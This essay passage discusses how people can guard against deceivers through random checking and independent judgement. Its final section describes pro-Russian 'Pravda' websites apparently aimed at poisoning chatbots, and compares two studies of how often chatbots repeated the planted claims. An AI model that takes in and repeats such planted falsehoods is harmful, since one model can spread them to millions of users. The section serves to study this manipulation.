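People can also make themselves unpredictable, so that a deceiver can't plan around their reactions. If all their decisions are unpredictable, their friends can't plan either. Being unpredictable only about which reports they check disrupts their friends' plans much less, and it is the recommended strategy in the checking game.

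One proposal is that people should rely more on their own observations and models and defer less to a single agreed view, because liars can mislead everyone who defers to that view by corrupting it. For example, if Alice saw Bob steal her wallet, she should be careful around him even if she can't convince anyone else. She should also share her evidence where she can, so that others can build on it.

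The main objection is that nobody can work out more than a tiny part of what they need to know, as Coady argued using the examples of births and maps. A shoemaker of ordinary ability may do better by accepting received opinion than by thinking for himself. Defenders answer that this holds only while society is stable and its sources are fairly benign, which was not true in eastern Europe in the late 1930s. They add that people can accept most things provisionally and re-examine a few at random. This seems right, but it makes the proposal much closer to ordinary trust with occasional checks. The independent thinking that remains takes time, and it replaces the risk of being lied to with the risk of making one's own mistakes.

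Bounded distrust works only where penalties for lying are still effective. Where nobody can catch or punish liars, withdrawing may be the best a hearer can do, but people who withdraw too early stop doing the checking that keeps sources honest.

### Websites aimed at language models

Deceivers can now target language models as well as people. Because millions of people may use the same model, a falsehood that it accepts can spread further than one that fools a single reader. Models can also give weight to features that are easy to produce, as Schuster and colleagues' experiment with repeated text showed.

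In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Because the sites had few human readers, researchers suspected that they were really meant for AI systems.

Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a much smaller effect. Four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, often while noting that the claims were disputed. The references tended to appear in answers about obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The questions may largely explain the difference between the two results, since NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods the network was known to have spread, and some of its questions assumed they were true.

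If the second explanation is right, publishing more reliable material on neglected subjects may protect models better than teaching them to be suspicious of everything. But both tests covered early attempts at deception, and sources that benefit from being believed will probably get better at deceiving.
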